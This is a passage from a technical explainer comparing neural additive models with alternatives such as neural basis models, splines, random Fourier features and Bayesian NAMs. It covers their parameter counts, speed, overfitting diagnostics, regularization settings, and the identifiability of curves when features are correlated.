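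Another team's comparison was less favourable to the NBM. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, tested both models on six datasets with between 561 and 5,000 features. The NAM was more accurate on four, although two of those leads were under a tenth of a percentage point. On guillermo, a dataset with 4,296 features and 16,000 training cases, the NAM's accuracy was 77.1% and the NBM's was 72.8%. Any loss from sharing the basis is therefore usually small, but sharing can't be relied on to increase accuracy.

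### Stored parameters and arithmetic

An NBM has fewer parameters than a NAM with the same features, but it does more arithmetic. The usual measure of arithmetic is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In a NAM, each parameter takes part in one operation per prediction, so the number of operations equals the number of parameters. An NBM runs one shared network on every feature, and this network is almost ten times the size of a NAM's feature network.

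Kishimoto and colleagues give formulas for the number of parameters and operations in each model. With batch normalization, each of a NAM's feature networks has 6,721 parameters, and the NBM's shared network has 64,044. For D features, the NAM has 6,721D parameters and needs the same number of operations. The NBM has 64,044 + 100D parameters and needs 64,144D operations.

| Features | NAM parameters | NBM parameters | NAM operations | NBM operations |
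|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67,000 | 65,000 | 67,000 | 641,000 |
| 100 | 672,000 | 74,000 | 672,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1,000 | 6.7 million | 164,000 | 6.7 million | 64 million |
| 10,000 | 67 million | 1.1 million | 67 million | 641 million |

Adding interaction terms makes both counts grow much faster with the number of features. D features form D(D − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for 8 features, 741 for 39 and 124,750 for 500. A network for a pair has 6,785 parameters, including 64 extra weights for the second input. Giving every pair its own network increases the FICO model from 262,000 parameters to 5.3 million. An NBM with pairs has a second shared network, which takes two inputs and usually has 200 outputs, so each pair adds only 200 coefficients and the FICO total is about 0.3 million. With pairs, the NBM has fewer parameters than the NAM from about 5 features upward.

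At 500 features with all pairs, Kishimoto and colleagues count 850 million parameters for the NAM and 25 million, a thirty-fourth as many, for the NBM. The NAM again needs 850 million operations per prediction, but the NBM needs 9,719 million, more than eleven times as many, because each of the 124,750 pairs of values has to pass through the shared network, which takes about 78,000 operations per pair.

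Training also has to keep each layer's intermediate results in memory until it has calculated the updates. For each pair and each case, the NBM's network produces 512 hidden values and 200 outputs. With 500 features and batches of 1,024 cases, one copy of these values at four bytes each would take about 364 gigabytes, compared with only 0.1 gigabytes for the parameters. This explains why Kishimoto and colleagues could not run either model with all pairs on more than 100 features, even on a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Smaller batches need less memory, and Radenovic and colleagues trained an NBM with all pairs of 278 bird features by using batches of 32.

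### Why the measured speeds disagree with the counts

Radenovic and colleagues measured an NBM to be faster than a NAM, although it should be almost ten times slower based on the number of operations. The table shows how many cases per second each model processed on one GPU, without interaction terms.

| Dataset | Features | NAM | NBM | NBM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 500,000 | 3.4 million | 6.8 times |
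| FICO | 39 | 123,000 | 821,000 | 6.7 times |
| CoverType | 54 | 80,000 | 530,000 | 6.6 times |
| iNaturalist Birds | 278 | 15,000 | 74,000 | 4.9 times |
| Newsgroups | 146,016 | 23 | 9,000 | 391 times |

GPUs work best on a few large matrix multiplications. With 39 features and a batch of 1,024 cases, an NBM sends 39,936 numbers through the same network at once. A NAM sends 1,024 numbers through each of 39 small networks, and the software has to organize this work so that the GPU isn't idle most of the time.

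The original NAM code ran the networks one after another in a loop. With about a hundred features, it trained around 20 times more slowly than an NBM. Radenovic and colleagues rewrote it with grouped convolution, a standard operation that lets one instruction handle many separate groups of inputs. The new version did the same calculation 2 to 10 times faster, though the NBM still trained about 5 times faster than the NAM. The table uses this faster version of the NAM.

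Kishimoto and colleagues then replaced grouped convolution with batched matrix products, which stack the weights of all the feature networks and multiply each set by its own inputs in a single call. This made the NAM's layers another 2 to 6 times faster. They used a newer GPU, so the two teams' figures aren't directly comparable, but this speed-up could remove most or all of the NBM's lead on ordinary tables. Even with the faster code, both kinds of model slowed down above 1,000 features.

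The gap on Newsgroups comes instead from how the two models handle absent words. A text contains only about 150 of the 146,016 words, and the other features are all zero. An NBM runs the shared network once for zero and reuses the result for every absent word, so it needs about 151 runs per text. In a NAM, each word has its own network with its own output for zero. Training changes these networks, so the model has to run all of them again for every batch. Radenovic and colleagues did not manage to train a NAM successfully on Newsgroups.

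A trained NAM, however, could avoid most of this work. The modeller could add up all the outputs for zero once, store the total, and correct it only for the words that appear in a text. The figure of 23 texts per second is therefore a fair measure of that code, but a trained NAM could run faster.

### Splines

Since each curve takes only one input, it may not need a deep network at all. Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023), in *Structural Neural Additive Models*, return to splines, the traditional choice for GAMs, and build them into a neural network as a layer. Each shape function is

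f(x) = β1 B1(x) + β2 B2(x) + ... + βk Bk(x)

The B functions are bell-shaped curves made of cubic polynomials joined at positions called knots along the feature's range. Training sets the β coefficients, so a curve with 20 knots needs about 20 parameters, or 40 if training also moves the knots. A penalty on the curve's second derivative discourages wiggles. Each coefficient controls the curve's height in one small region, so a reader can interpret it, unlike a weight deep inside a feature network.

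Luber and colleagues report that their model has fewer than 2,400 parameters, while the NAMs they compared it with have more than 500,000, about 200 times as many. Much of this gap exists because those NAMs are unusually large. The standard 64-64-32 NAM needs about 54,000 parameters for California Housing, about 22 times as many as their model, and about 200,000 even for the fraud data, which has 30 features.

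They also report a much lower error on California Housing, 0.396 against 0.483 for the better of their two NAMs. (They standardized the prices, so these errors aren't comparable with the ones above.) This result says little about splines, because their model has a joint term for latitude and longitude while the NAMs treat the two separately. On the other three datasets the results are mixed:

- For medical insurance charges, the error is 0.487 against 0.497, a smaller gap than the variation between test parts.
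- For card fraud, the AUC is 0.948 against 0.913.
- For FICO, the AUC is 0.782 against 0.799, so the NAM does better, although Luber and colleagues list FICO among the datasets where their model wins.

Splines have trouble with jumps. A curve with 20 knots could not follow the 100 random levels of Agarwal and colleagues' toy test. Movable knots help because training can crowd several of them around a jump. But the formula divides by the distance between neighbouring knots, which causes numerical problems when that distance is small, so Luber and colleagues have to penalize knots that get too close. They also offer a faster version that replaces the cubic pieces with a similar bell-shaped function. This version has up to 9,600 parameters and no longer guarantees a smooth curve.

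### Random Fourier features

Another way to save parameters is to choose the basis functions at random and never train them. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, build every curve from S cosine waves:

fi(x) = √(2/S) × [wi1 cos(z1 x/bi + c1) + ... + wiS cos(zS x/bi + cS)]

They draw each z from a standard normal distribution and each c uniformly from 0 to 2π, or space them on a grid. All features share these values, which stay fixed, so training sets only the weights w. As S increases, the model approaches a sum of Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves in which nearby points have similar heights. The width bi determines what counts as nearby for feature i.

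S = 100 works well in the paper's tests, so the model needs 100 weights per feature and one bias. For the 39 FICO features, that is 3,901 parameters, about one sixty-seventh of the NAM's total. California Housing needs 801 and the 12-feature Bikeshare dataset needs 1,201, though the published table appears to swap these two counts.

This is an NBM whose shared network has a single layer of frozen units, so a large enough NBM could express anything it can. It is easier to fit, though, because with the basis functions fixed, the prediction is a linear function of the weights. Fitting them is ordinary linear or logistic regression on 100 new columns per feature. With the usual penalty on large weights, this regression has a single best solution, so the model, unlike a NAM, gives the same curves every time for the same set of waves.

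On LCD, a lending dataset with 5 features and 10,000 training cases, Zhang, Barr and Paisley report that one pass through the data took 5.5 seconds for a NAM and 3.5 for an NBM, both on a GPU. Their own model and the EBM each took 0.05 seconds on a CPU. Little of that difference can come from arithmetic. One pass of the NAM takes roughly a billion multiply-accumulate operations, including those that calculate the updates, and a GPU that handles trillions per second should finish them in about a millisecond. Moving data and starting thousands of small jobs probably take up most of the 5.5 seconds.

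The cosine model seems to be no less accurate than the NAM. It had a higher AUC on seven of eight yes-or-no datasets, by at most 0.014, and was behind by 0.003 on MIMIC-II. Zhang, Barr and Paisley give no measure of variation for these scores, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. They also point out that plain logistic regression, which fits only straight lines, does nearly as well on several of the datasets. On those datasets, how a model computes its curves hardly affects accuracy. On LCD, for example, logistic regression reaches an AUC of 0.946, against 0.952 for the cosine model and 0.949 for the NAM.

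The modeller again gives up sharp detail. About 95% of the z values lie between −2 and 2, so few of the waves are shorter than about 3b, and a sum of longer waves blurs a sudden jump. A smaller b sharpens the curve at the jump but also lets it wiggle everywhere else, because one width applies to the feature's whole range. Such a model could smooth away details like the drops in risk just past blood pressures of 175 and 200 in MIMIC-II.

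### Low-rank polynomials

The scalable polynomial additive model (SPAM) deals with the growth that comes from interactions. A polynomial that multiplies up to K features together needs on the order of D^K weights. With 500 features and K = 3, that is 125 million. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model*, explain how SPAM avoids storing them. It takes a weighted sum of all the features, raises it to a power, and adds up several such terms:

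prediction = b + Σk Σr λkr (ukr · x)^k

Here k runs from 1 to K, and r runs from 1 to R, the number of terms for each power. Each ukr is a list of D weights, ukr · x is the weighted sum of the features, and λkr scales the term. For two features, one term might be (2x1 + 3x2)², which expands to 4x1² + 12x1x2 + 9x2². The numbers 2 and 3 determine all three weights in the expansion. With 500 features, 500 numbers would determine 125,250 weights. Using these terms reduces the number of parameters from the order of D^K to the order of D × K × R. With 500 features, K = 3 and R = 100, that is about 150,000 instead of 125 million.

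A reader can still expand the powers and find the weight of any pair, but those weights aren't independent. In the example, the 12 follows from the 4 and the 9, and only adding more terms can change it. Each feature's curve is also a polynomial of degree at most K. A cubic can turn only twice, so it couldn't reproduce a risk curve with several separate drops.

Chen and colleagues extend the method to images by replacing each long list of weights with one list for rows and one for columns. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the simplest version needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024. In both forms, the saving matters most when the modeller wants interactions. For a model of tabular data that uses only single-feature curves, splines or cosines fit more varied shapes with a similar number of parameters.

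### Pretrained models that output the curves

Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained GAMformer in advance on artificial tables, so it needs no training on the modeller's own data. Given a new table, it sorts each feature's values into 64 bins, with about the same number of training cases in each, and combines them with the known outcomes. Twelve layers then alternate between comparing the features of a single case and comparing the cases on a single feature. A small final network outputs the height of each feature's curve in each of the 64 bins, separately for each class. To make a prediction, the model looks up one height per feature and adds them.

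GAMformer has 50.8 million parameters, nearly a thousand times as many as a NAM for California Housing. But the user never adjusts them, and the GAM that the network produces is only a table, with 512 numbers per class for eight features. The model's size therefore depends on whether one counts the network that produces the curves or the curves themselves.

Mueller and colleagues report that GAMformer is about as accurate as other leading GAMs on classification benchmarks. They also compared it with the EBM on artificial data with a simple linear pattern, varying the number of cases and features. With 64 features and 512 cases, GAMformer had an AUC of 0.95 and the EBM 0.89. With only 32 cases and the same number of features, GAMformer fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, while the EBM reached 0.63. This last result contradicts the caption's claim that GAMformer matched or beat the EBM in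 every setting.

GAMformer's main limits are on size. Mueller and colleagues pretrained it on tables with up to 100 features and say that going beyond that is problematic. Their version handles at most 10 classes. The computation needed to estimate the curves grows with the square of both the number of features and the number of rows, so a table with ten times as many rows takes about a hundred times as much computation. Making predictions afterwards takes little.

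Not all later pretrained models produce GAMs. AlphaNeural's *ShapPFN* page describes a model that outputs a base value and one contribution per feature in a single pass. The model learns to make these contributions match Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Because a feature's Shapley value generally depends on the case's other features, the output explains one prediction at a time and doesn't give a fixed curve for each feature. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models* (2026) proposes using a pretrained model only to suggest which interactions to include in an ordinary GAM.

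### When the number of parameters matters

NAMs have many parameters compared with linear regression or splines, but for most tables this makes no practical difference. A NAM with 54,000 parameters takes up about 216 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter, and one with 1,000 features takes up 27 megabytes, which any laptop can handle.

The number of parameters matters even less after training. A single-feature curve is easy to replace with a table of its values at, for example, 1,000 points, with linear interpolation between them. Prediction then takes one lookup and one addition per feature, as in an EBM, however large the original network was. This works less well for pairs of features, because a grid of 100 by 100 points has 10,000 entries, more than the number of parameters in the network it would replace.

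The count does matter for memory. The 984 million parameters for Newsgroups take up 3.9 gigabytes, and training with Adam needs about four times that, since it also keeps a gradient and two running averages for every parameter. Some statistical methods need even more memory per parameter. Luber and colleagues calculate uncertainty bands from a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which takes up 23 megabytes for 2,400 parameters and would take up a terabyte for 500,000.

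Training time is a more common problem. Agarwal and colleagues' ensembles took 100 training runs per dataset, and tuning the settings multiplies that number. A faster model helps a great deal here, but parameter counts are a poor guide to speed, as the NBM shows.

None of these models shortens the explanation, because each still has one curve per feature. A computer can store a 1,000-feature NAM without trouble, but a person would not read all 1,000 plots.

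A reasonable choice for models without interactions therefore depends on the number of features roughly as follows.

| Features | Size of a standard NAM | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Up to 0.3 MB | A NAM, since an NBM would be no smaller |
| 10 to 100 | 0.3 to 2.7 MB | A NAM if it trains fast enough, otherwise an NBM or cosines |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.7 to 27 MB | An NBM or cosines |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27 to 270 MB | An NBM if slow training is acceptable, otherwise feature selection first |
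| Over 10,000, mostly non-zero | Over 270 MB | Feature selection first |
| Over 10,000, mostly zero | Over 270 MB | An NBM that computes the value for zero once, up to about a million features |

The limits of 10,000 and one million in the last rows are Radenovic and colleagues' estimates for the NBM. The boundaries at 10 and 100 are less firm, and a modeller may have reasons to depart from them. Splines suit someone who needs uncertainty bands or interpretable coefficients, and cosines suit someone who needs the same curves from every run. If sharp jumps matter, a NAM with ExUs or an EBM is safer than splines or cosines. With all pairs included, the NBM is smaller from about 5 features. But 100 features make 4,950 pairs, and beyond that the modeller should select pairs before training.

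## Detecting and limiting overfitting

Duong and colleagues' second criticism of NAMs is that they are prone to overfitting. Radenovic and colleagues partly agree. They say regularization is crucial for NAMs but brings only small gains for their own NBM. Overfitting can show up in a NAM's losses, as in any model's, and also in its curves.

### Signs and tests

The basic test for overfitting compares the loss on training cases with the loss on validation cases. Some gap is normal, because training directly lowers the loss on the training cases. If the validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is probably overfitting. Suppose that between 50 and 500 passes through the data, the training loss falls from 0.30 to 0.22 but the validation loss rises from 0.32 to 0.37. Those 450 extra passes made the model worse at predicting new cases. A modeller who tries many settings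 and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss can also overfit the validation cases, so the final check must use test cases that played no part in any choice.

The loss can reveal problems that the AUC misses, because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) predicted deaths in HiRID, a database of 27,347 intensive-care patients. Their ordinary NAM and their Bayesian version ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.896 and 0.901, but their test losses were 0.228 and 0.174. These losses mean that the models gave the true outcome a probability of about 80% and 84%, as a geometric average. Since the rankings were so similar, the problem was probably in the NAM's probabilities, which were most likely too extreme.

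Jagged curves are a weaker sign of overfitting, because real risks sometimes jump. In Agarwal and colleagues' toy test, the ExU network's jagged curve was mostly right. With 100 labels at each point, the observed rate is usually within about 0.05 of the true probability, while the true probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, so most of the jumps would reappear with new labels at the same points. With only one label per point, an equally close fit would mostly be fitting noise. To tell real jumps from noise, one can train separately on two halves of the data and see which jumps appear in both.

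A modeller can also measure the spread of the curves from different runs by centring them and computing their standard deviation at each value of the feature. The spread is usually largest where there are few data points. If only 5 of 10,000 patients have a heart rate above 180, the curve can change a lot in that range with hardly any effect on the average loss. Runs on the same data can all fit the same chance pattern, so it is safer to vary the training cases as well as the starting weights.

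An overfitted NAM may learn a curve for a feature that has no effect. Bouchiat and colleagues saw this happen with artificial data that included one such feature. On real data, a modeller can add a shuffled copy of a real column, which keeps its values but breaks any link with the outcome. The modeller can then measure each curve's size as the average absolute value of the centred curve over the training cases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. If the shuffled column scores 0.05, a score of 0.06 for a real feature is little evidence that the feature has an effect.

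### What the number of parameters shows

The standard NAM for Radenovic and colleagues' FICO data has 262,000 parameters for 7,321 training rows, or about 36 per row. An ordinary linear regression with that many parameters could fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways.

A NAM can't use its parameters so freely. The feature network for a yes-or-no column has 6,401 parameters but only two possible outputs, and centring leaves just one of these free. If each of the 39 FICO features had ten distinct values, the whole model would have nine free outputs per feature plus the bias, for a total of 352 free numbers, however large the networks were. There would be about 21 rows of data for each of these numbers.

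An unrestricted network can give every combination of values its own prediction. If the 7,321 rows were spread evenly, each value of one feature would have 732 rows, each combination of values for two features would have 73, and each combination for four features would have fewer than one. An unrestricted network can therefore memorize individual applicants, while a NAM must fit each height to hundreds of them at once.

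This protection is weaker for features with thousands of distinct values, such as income, because a jagged enough curve could have a separate height for almost every row. It also weakens as features are added. Gisette, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 5,000 features and 5,600 training rows, so even a model with one straight line per feature has nearly as many slopes as rows.

The training procedure also provides some protection. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the ReLU networks learned smooth curves in the toy test because such networks are biased towards smoothness, as other researchers have found. A NAM with ExUs has less of this protection against noise. Zhang and colleagues say later work suggests that ReLUs do better in practice, and Luber and colleagues found this on three of their four datasets.

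The six datasets that Kishimoto and colleagues used allow a rough check of whether the number of parameters per row predicts overfitting. The table compares the NAM, which has 6,721 parameters per feature, with logistic regression, which has one weight per feature for each class.

| Dataset | NAM parameters per training row | Logistic regression accuracy | NAM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 34 | 89.90% | 89.50% |
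| F-MNIST (images of clothing) | 88 | 84.70% | 86.34% |
| HAR (movements recorded by phone) | 460 | 98.20% | 98.50% |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 660 | 95.83% | 95.34% |
| guillermo | 1,800 | 72.03% | 77.14% |
| Gisette | 6,000 | 97.86% | 97.15% |

There is no clear relationship between the number of parameters per row and the NAM's performance. The NAM loses on Epsilon, where it has the fewest parameters per row, and has its largest win on guillermo, where it has 1,800. On Gisette, it classifies 97% of the digits correctly even with 6,000 parameters per row.

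A NAM can represent any straight line for each feature, so it could have matched logistic regression on all six datasets. Where it did worse, the cause was the fitting. The difference on Gisette is only about 10 of the 1,400 test images, which could be chance. On Epsilon it is about 400 of 100,000 test cases, which is five times the NAM's standard deviation between runs.

Overfitting may explain the weak result on Epsilon, but so could poor tuning or incomplete training. Kishimoto and colleagues report only test accuracy, which can't distinguish between these explanations. Logistic regression also beat an unrestricted neural network and XGBoost on both Epsilon and Gisette. The true patterns in these datasets may be close to linear, in which case a flexible model would gain little from its flexibility and could fit noise.

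### How far the curves vary between runs

Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 NAMs and 100 NBMs on California Housing with different random seeds. For each model type, they computed the standard deviation of each feature's curve across the 100 models and averaged it over the eight features. The average was 0.992 (about $99,000) for the NAMs and 0.199 (about $20,000) for the NBMs.

The NAM's curves varied between runs by more than its typical prediction error of about $57,000, but the error itself hardly changed, with a standard deviation of about $500. Most of the variation therefore had little effect on predictions. According to Radenovic and colleagues, the curves diverged mainly where there were few data points. Correlated features can also make curves diverge.

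Radenovic and colleagues blame the instability on NAMs having too many parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because California Housing is the one dataset in their comparison where the NAM has fewer parameters than the NBM, 54,000 against 65,000. Their other explanation fits better, which is that each network in a NAM learns from only its own feature, while all eight features train the NBM's shared network and only the coefficients are learned from a single feature.

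These figures are good evidence that a single NAM's curves are unreliable where training data is sparse. They are weaker evidence of overfitting, because all 100 models were trained on the same data. The spread would be zero if every model learned the same curve, even if that curve followed noise or was flat where there was a real effect.

### The regularized loss

Agarwal and colleagues train NAMs to minimize

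L = average over cases of [l + λ1 × (f1(x1)² + ... + fK(xK)²) / K] + λ2 × γ

Here l is the ordinary loss for one case, λ1 sets the strength of the output penalty, and λ2 sets the strength of the weight decay, γ. The output penalty is the mean squared contribution, and it keeps each feature's contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one. The weight decay is the sum of the squared weights in each feature network, averaged over the networks.

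In the earlier example, the features contributed +0.9, −0.3 and +0.6 to the 84-year-old patient's prediction. The mean square of these contributions is (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.36)/3 = 0.42. With λ1 = 0.3, the value Agarwal and colleagues chose for MIMIC-II, the output penalty adds 0.13 to the patient's loss, which is 0.37 before the penalty if the patient survives.

The output penalty biases the model's predictions. If a curve can move freely at each value and no other constraint applies, setting the derivative of L to zero shows that, among patients for whom the feature contributes f, the observed death rate exceeds the average predicted risk by 2λ1f/K. With 17 features, λ1 = 0.3 and f = 0.6, the model underestimates these patients' risk by about two percentage points. The number of patients makes no difference, because both the loss and the penalty count once per patient. The penalty therefore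 shrinks a peak based on a thousand patients by as much as an accidental one based on ten. Weight decay does not grow with the number of patients in a region, so it constrains the curve more where there are fewer of them.

Dropout has no term in the formula. During training it randomly deletes hidden units, each with probability r, and scales up the rest to compensate. If the loss is squared error and the deletions are in the last hidden layer, the average effect is the same as adding this penalty for each feature network:

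r/(1 − r) × [(a1h1)² + (a2h2)² + ...]

Here h is a unit's output and a is its output weight. A single unit that creates a jump of height 1 incurs a penalty of r/(1 − r). A hundred units that each contribute 0.01 to the same jump together incur a hundredth of that. Dropout therefore discourages sharp features that depend on one or two units, but still allows jumps that many units support. The factor r/(1 − r) is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 4 at a rate of 0.8, so the penalty is 16 times as strong at the higher rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, the formula is only approximate.

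Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with the age curve for MIMIC-II. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the partial networks left after the deletions give very jagged curves, while the full network gives a much smoother one.

Feature dropout deletes whole feature networks in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues use it to spread contributions across correlated features, so that the model doesn't rely on just one of them.

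Early stopping ends training once the validation loss stops improving. Luber and colleagues, who call NAMs "notoriously overparameterized", stopped after 100 passes without improvement and found no overfitting in any of their models. Every run stopped before the limit of 1,000 passes, including those on their smallest dataset, which covers medical insurance charges and has only 1,338 rows. This supports the view that a large NAM can be safe on a small dataset, but only for NAMs trained with early stopping. Luber and colleagues publish only test scores, so readers can't check the gap between training and validation loss.

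Averaging an ensemble reduces the variation between runs but can't remove an error that all the runs share. If the runs vary independently, averaging M curves divides their spread by √M. On California Housing, an average of 20 NAMs would then have a spread of 0.992/√20, or about 0.22, and it would take about 25 NAMs to match the 0.199 of a single NBM.

### The tuned settings

Agarwal and colleagues chose the strength of each remedy separately for each dataset, using validation results.

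| Setting | MIMIC-II | Credit Fraud | COMPAS | FICO | California Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | ExU | ExU | ReLU | ReLU | ReLU |
| Dropout | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature dropout | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Output penalty (λ1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay (λ2) | 0.000096 | 0.000005 | 0 | 0.000011 | 0.000001 |

The NAM for California Housing needed almost no regularization. It used neither kind of dropout, and both penalties were at the bottom of the ranges that Agarwal and colleagues searched. The model had 54,000 parameters and roughly 14,000 training rows, yet it needed little beyond early stopping and an ensemble, which suggests that NAMs do not always overfit badly.

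Credit Fraud needed very heavy dropout despite its many rows, because only about 344 of its 492 frauds are in the training data at any one time. With 1,024 ExUs per feature, a NAM could fit narrow spikes to individual frauds. At a dropout rate of 0.8, only about 205 of those units are active at each training step, so a spike that depends on a few units usually disappears. For rare outcomes, the number of positive cases is a better guide to the risk of overfitting than the number of rows.

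The settings differ so much that there is no safe default. A dropout rate of 0.8 might smooth away real detail in the housing curves, and a rate of 0 might let the fraud model overfit. NBMs also need tuning. Radenovic and colleagues use basis dropout, which randomly drops some of the shared basis functions, and their tuned rates were 0.05 for California Housing, 0.7 for FICO and 0.9 for Credit Fraud. The rates of 0.7 and 0.9 cast doubt on the claim that regularization matters much less for an NBM.

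### Bayesian NAMs

The NAM in the table uses the same output penalty and weight decay for every feature. Bouchiat and colleagues instead use the training data to set a separate constraint for each feature, and they put an uncertainty band around each curve. They call their method the LA-NAM, after the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with a normal distribution centered at its peak.

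Before seeing the data, the method treats every weight in feature d's network as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λd. A large λd keeps the weights near zero and the curve flat. Training finds the most probable weights given the data. The method then treats the network as linear in its weights near that solution, which gives a covariance matrix for them:

Σd = [sum over cases of γn Jn'Jn + λd I]⁻¹

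Jn lists how much the curve's value for case n changes with each weight, Jn' is its transpose, and I is the identity matrix. For a yes-or-no outcome, γn is p(1 − p). The variance of the curve at x is J(x) Σd J(x)', and the square root of this variance gives the width of the band.

For example, suppose a feature network has one weight, f(x) = wx, and is fitted to 100 patients with x equal to 1 or −1 and a predicted risk of about 11%. Then p(1 − p) is about 0.1 for each patient, and the sum over patients is about 10. With λ = 1, the variance of w is about 1/(10 + 1), so the curve at x = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.30. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation drops to about 0.03. The constraint matters less as data accumulate, which is not true of the output penalty.

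To choose λd, Bouchiat and colleagues maximize an estimate of the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights that the prior distribution allows. It is low if the curve fits badly, but also if the curve has flexibility that it doesn't need. At the best value,

λd = P / (sum of squared weights + sum of their variances)

where P is the number of weights in the network. In the one-weight example with 100 patients, a fitted weight of 2 gives λ = 1/(4 + 0.09), or about 0.24, which is a weak constraint. A fitted weight of 0.1 gives 1/(0.01 + 0.09) = 10. Refitting with this stronger constraint shrinks the weight, which raises λ again, and after enough rounds the curve is flat. The LA-NAM can switch off an irrelevant feature in this way without validation data. In the artificial data with an irrelevant feature, it correctly gave that feature no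 effect.

Bouchiat and colleagues compared the two models on 14 public datasets. The LA-NAM had a lower average test loss on 13 and tied on the largest. Some of the results are below, with negative log-likelihood as the loss.

| Dataset | Rows | NAM | LA-NAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 270 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Yacht | 308 | 2.24 | 1.81 |
| Breast | 569 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.46 | 3.25 |
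| Power | 9,568 | 2.89 | 2.85 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

The gap mostly narrows as datasets get larger, as one would expect if the NAM overfits small ones, and this is the best evidence here that it does. But the gap may have other causes. Bouchiat and colleagues held out 12.5% of the NAM's training data for validation and none of the LA-NAM's, which matters most when there are only a few hundred rows. In regression, they also estimated the NAM's noise level from its training errors. If these errors are too small, the loss on new cases goes up even when the predictions are good. One larger dataset, Naval, breaks the pattern, with losses of −3.87 and −7.24 on 11,934 rows.

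On MIMIC-III, a later version of the MIMIC-II database, the LA-NAM raised the AUC for predicting deaths from 0.776 to 0.796. A Gaussian-process model built from single-feature curves reached 0.799, so this benefit doesn't require a neural network. LightGBM, which can combine features freely, reached 0.806.

The LA-NAM's bands can be too narrow when features carry the same information, because the method calculates a separate covariance matrix for each network and ignores the covariances between networks. Suppose the example with 100 patients had two identical features, each with its own weight. The data would then determine only the sum of the weights, and the correct standard deviation of each weight would be 0.72. The separate calculation still gives 0.30, which makes the band less than half the correct width.

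A feature with a flat LA-NAM curve can still be related to the outcome. On MIMIC-III, the curve for bicarbonate was flat even though bicarbonate is related to the risk of death, because another blood measurement, the anion gap, already captured the same risk.

The Laplace approximation describes the weights around only one solution, so it also misses the differences between training runs. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026), which adapts NAMs to effects spread over time, therefore combines the approximation with an ensemble. It applies the approximation to the last layer of each member, averages the members' variances, and adds the variance between their curves. If the average variance is 0.09 and the variance between members is 0.16, the total is 0.25. The standard deviation is then 0.5, compared with 0.3 from the first source alone and 0.4 from the second.

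*SoftCVI* (2024) uses a different approximation, variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the whole range of plausible weights. Its Bayesian NAM has one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units per feature. The paper warns that the true distribution often has many separate peaks, which makes it hard to judge how good such approximations are. It also includes a simple check for any model that gives prediction intervals. About half of the test outcomes should fall within the middle 50% of the predicted range.

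The dropout bands of Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo are easier to compute, but their width depends on the dropout rate. At a rate of 0, which worked best for FICO and California Housing, every repeated prediction would be identical, so the band would have zero width even with very little data.

### An odd curve that is not overfitted

The drop at 332 in the MIMIC-II oxygen curve comes from filling in missing values with the mean, although it looks like overfitting because it is narrow and has no medical meaning. It would pass most of the tests above. Patients with the filled-in value are also in the validation data and have a lower risk, so the drop improves the validation loss, and the curves from different runs should agree on it. Stronger regularization could flatten the drop, but the predictions would get worse and the problem in the data would remain.

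Agarwal and colleagues explain that this kind of artefact appears as a jump exactly at the column's mean, towards the risk level that the curve gives to healthy patients. To confirm the cause, a modeller can retrain without the filled-in rows, or add a column for "not measured", and see whether the jump disappears. The artefact matters most when the model is used at another hospital. If that hospital measures every patient, a reading of 332 is real, and the model will underestimate the risk.

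In the MIMIC-II curves, risk also drops near a bilirubin level of 35 and again above 50. Agarwal and colleagues think the drop above 50 is real, because patients at that level begin to receive dialysis and other critical care, but they have no explanation for the one near 35. Retraining on different samples of patients could help explain it. If the drop appears in only some of the samples, it is probably noise, but if it appears in all of them, it more likely reflects how the hospital treated these patients or recorded their results.

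## Checking whether the curves are the only ones that fit

When features depend on one another, a NAM with accurate predictions and stable, plausible curves may be only one of many models that fit equally well.

### Two identical features

Suppose a hospital's table contains the same measurement x twice, as x1 and x2, and its total effect on the log-odds is 3x. A NAM can split this effect between the two curves in any way that adds up to 3x.

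| Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Total if both are 1 | Total if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | Mean squared contribution if both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1.5x | 1.5x | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 10x | −7x | 3 | 10 | 74.5 |

All three models make the same prediction for every patient in the hospital's data, so no test on those data can tell them apart. But x2 looks irrelevant in one model's plot, harmful in another's and protective in the third's. The predictions differ only if the columns stop matching, for example because one column starts to record zeros.

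The training settings may determine how the model splits an effect between features. Agarwal and colleagues' output penalty is smallest when the split is even, and feature dropout also favours sharing the effect. With a strong enough penalty, the model would learn 1.5x for each feature in every run, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the data determine the curves.

The split also matters if someone deletes a curve, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest doing for race. Deleting the curve for x1 leaves an effect of 0, 1.5x or −7x, depending on the model. If other features can stand in for race, some of its effect may remain in their curves.

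### Concurvity

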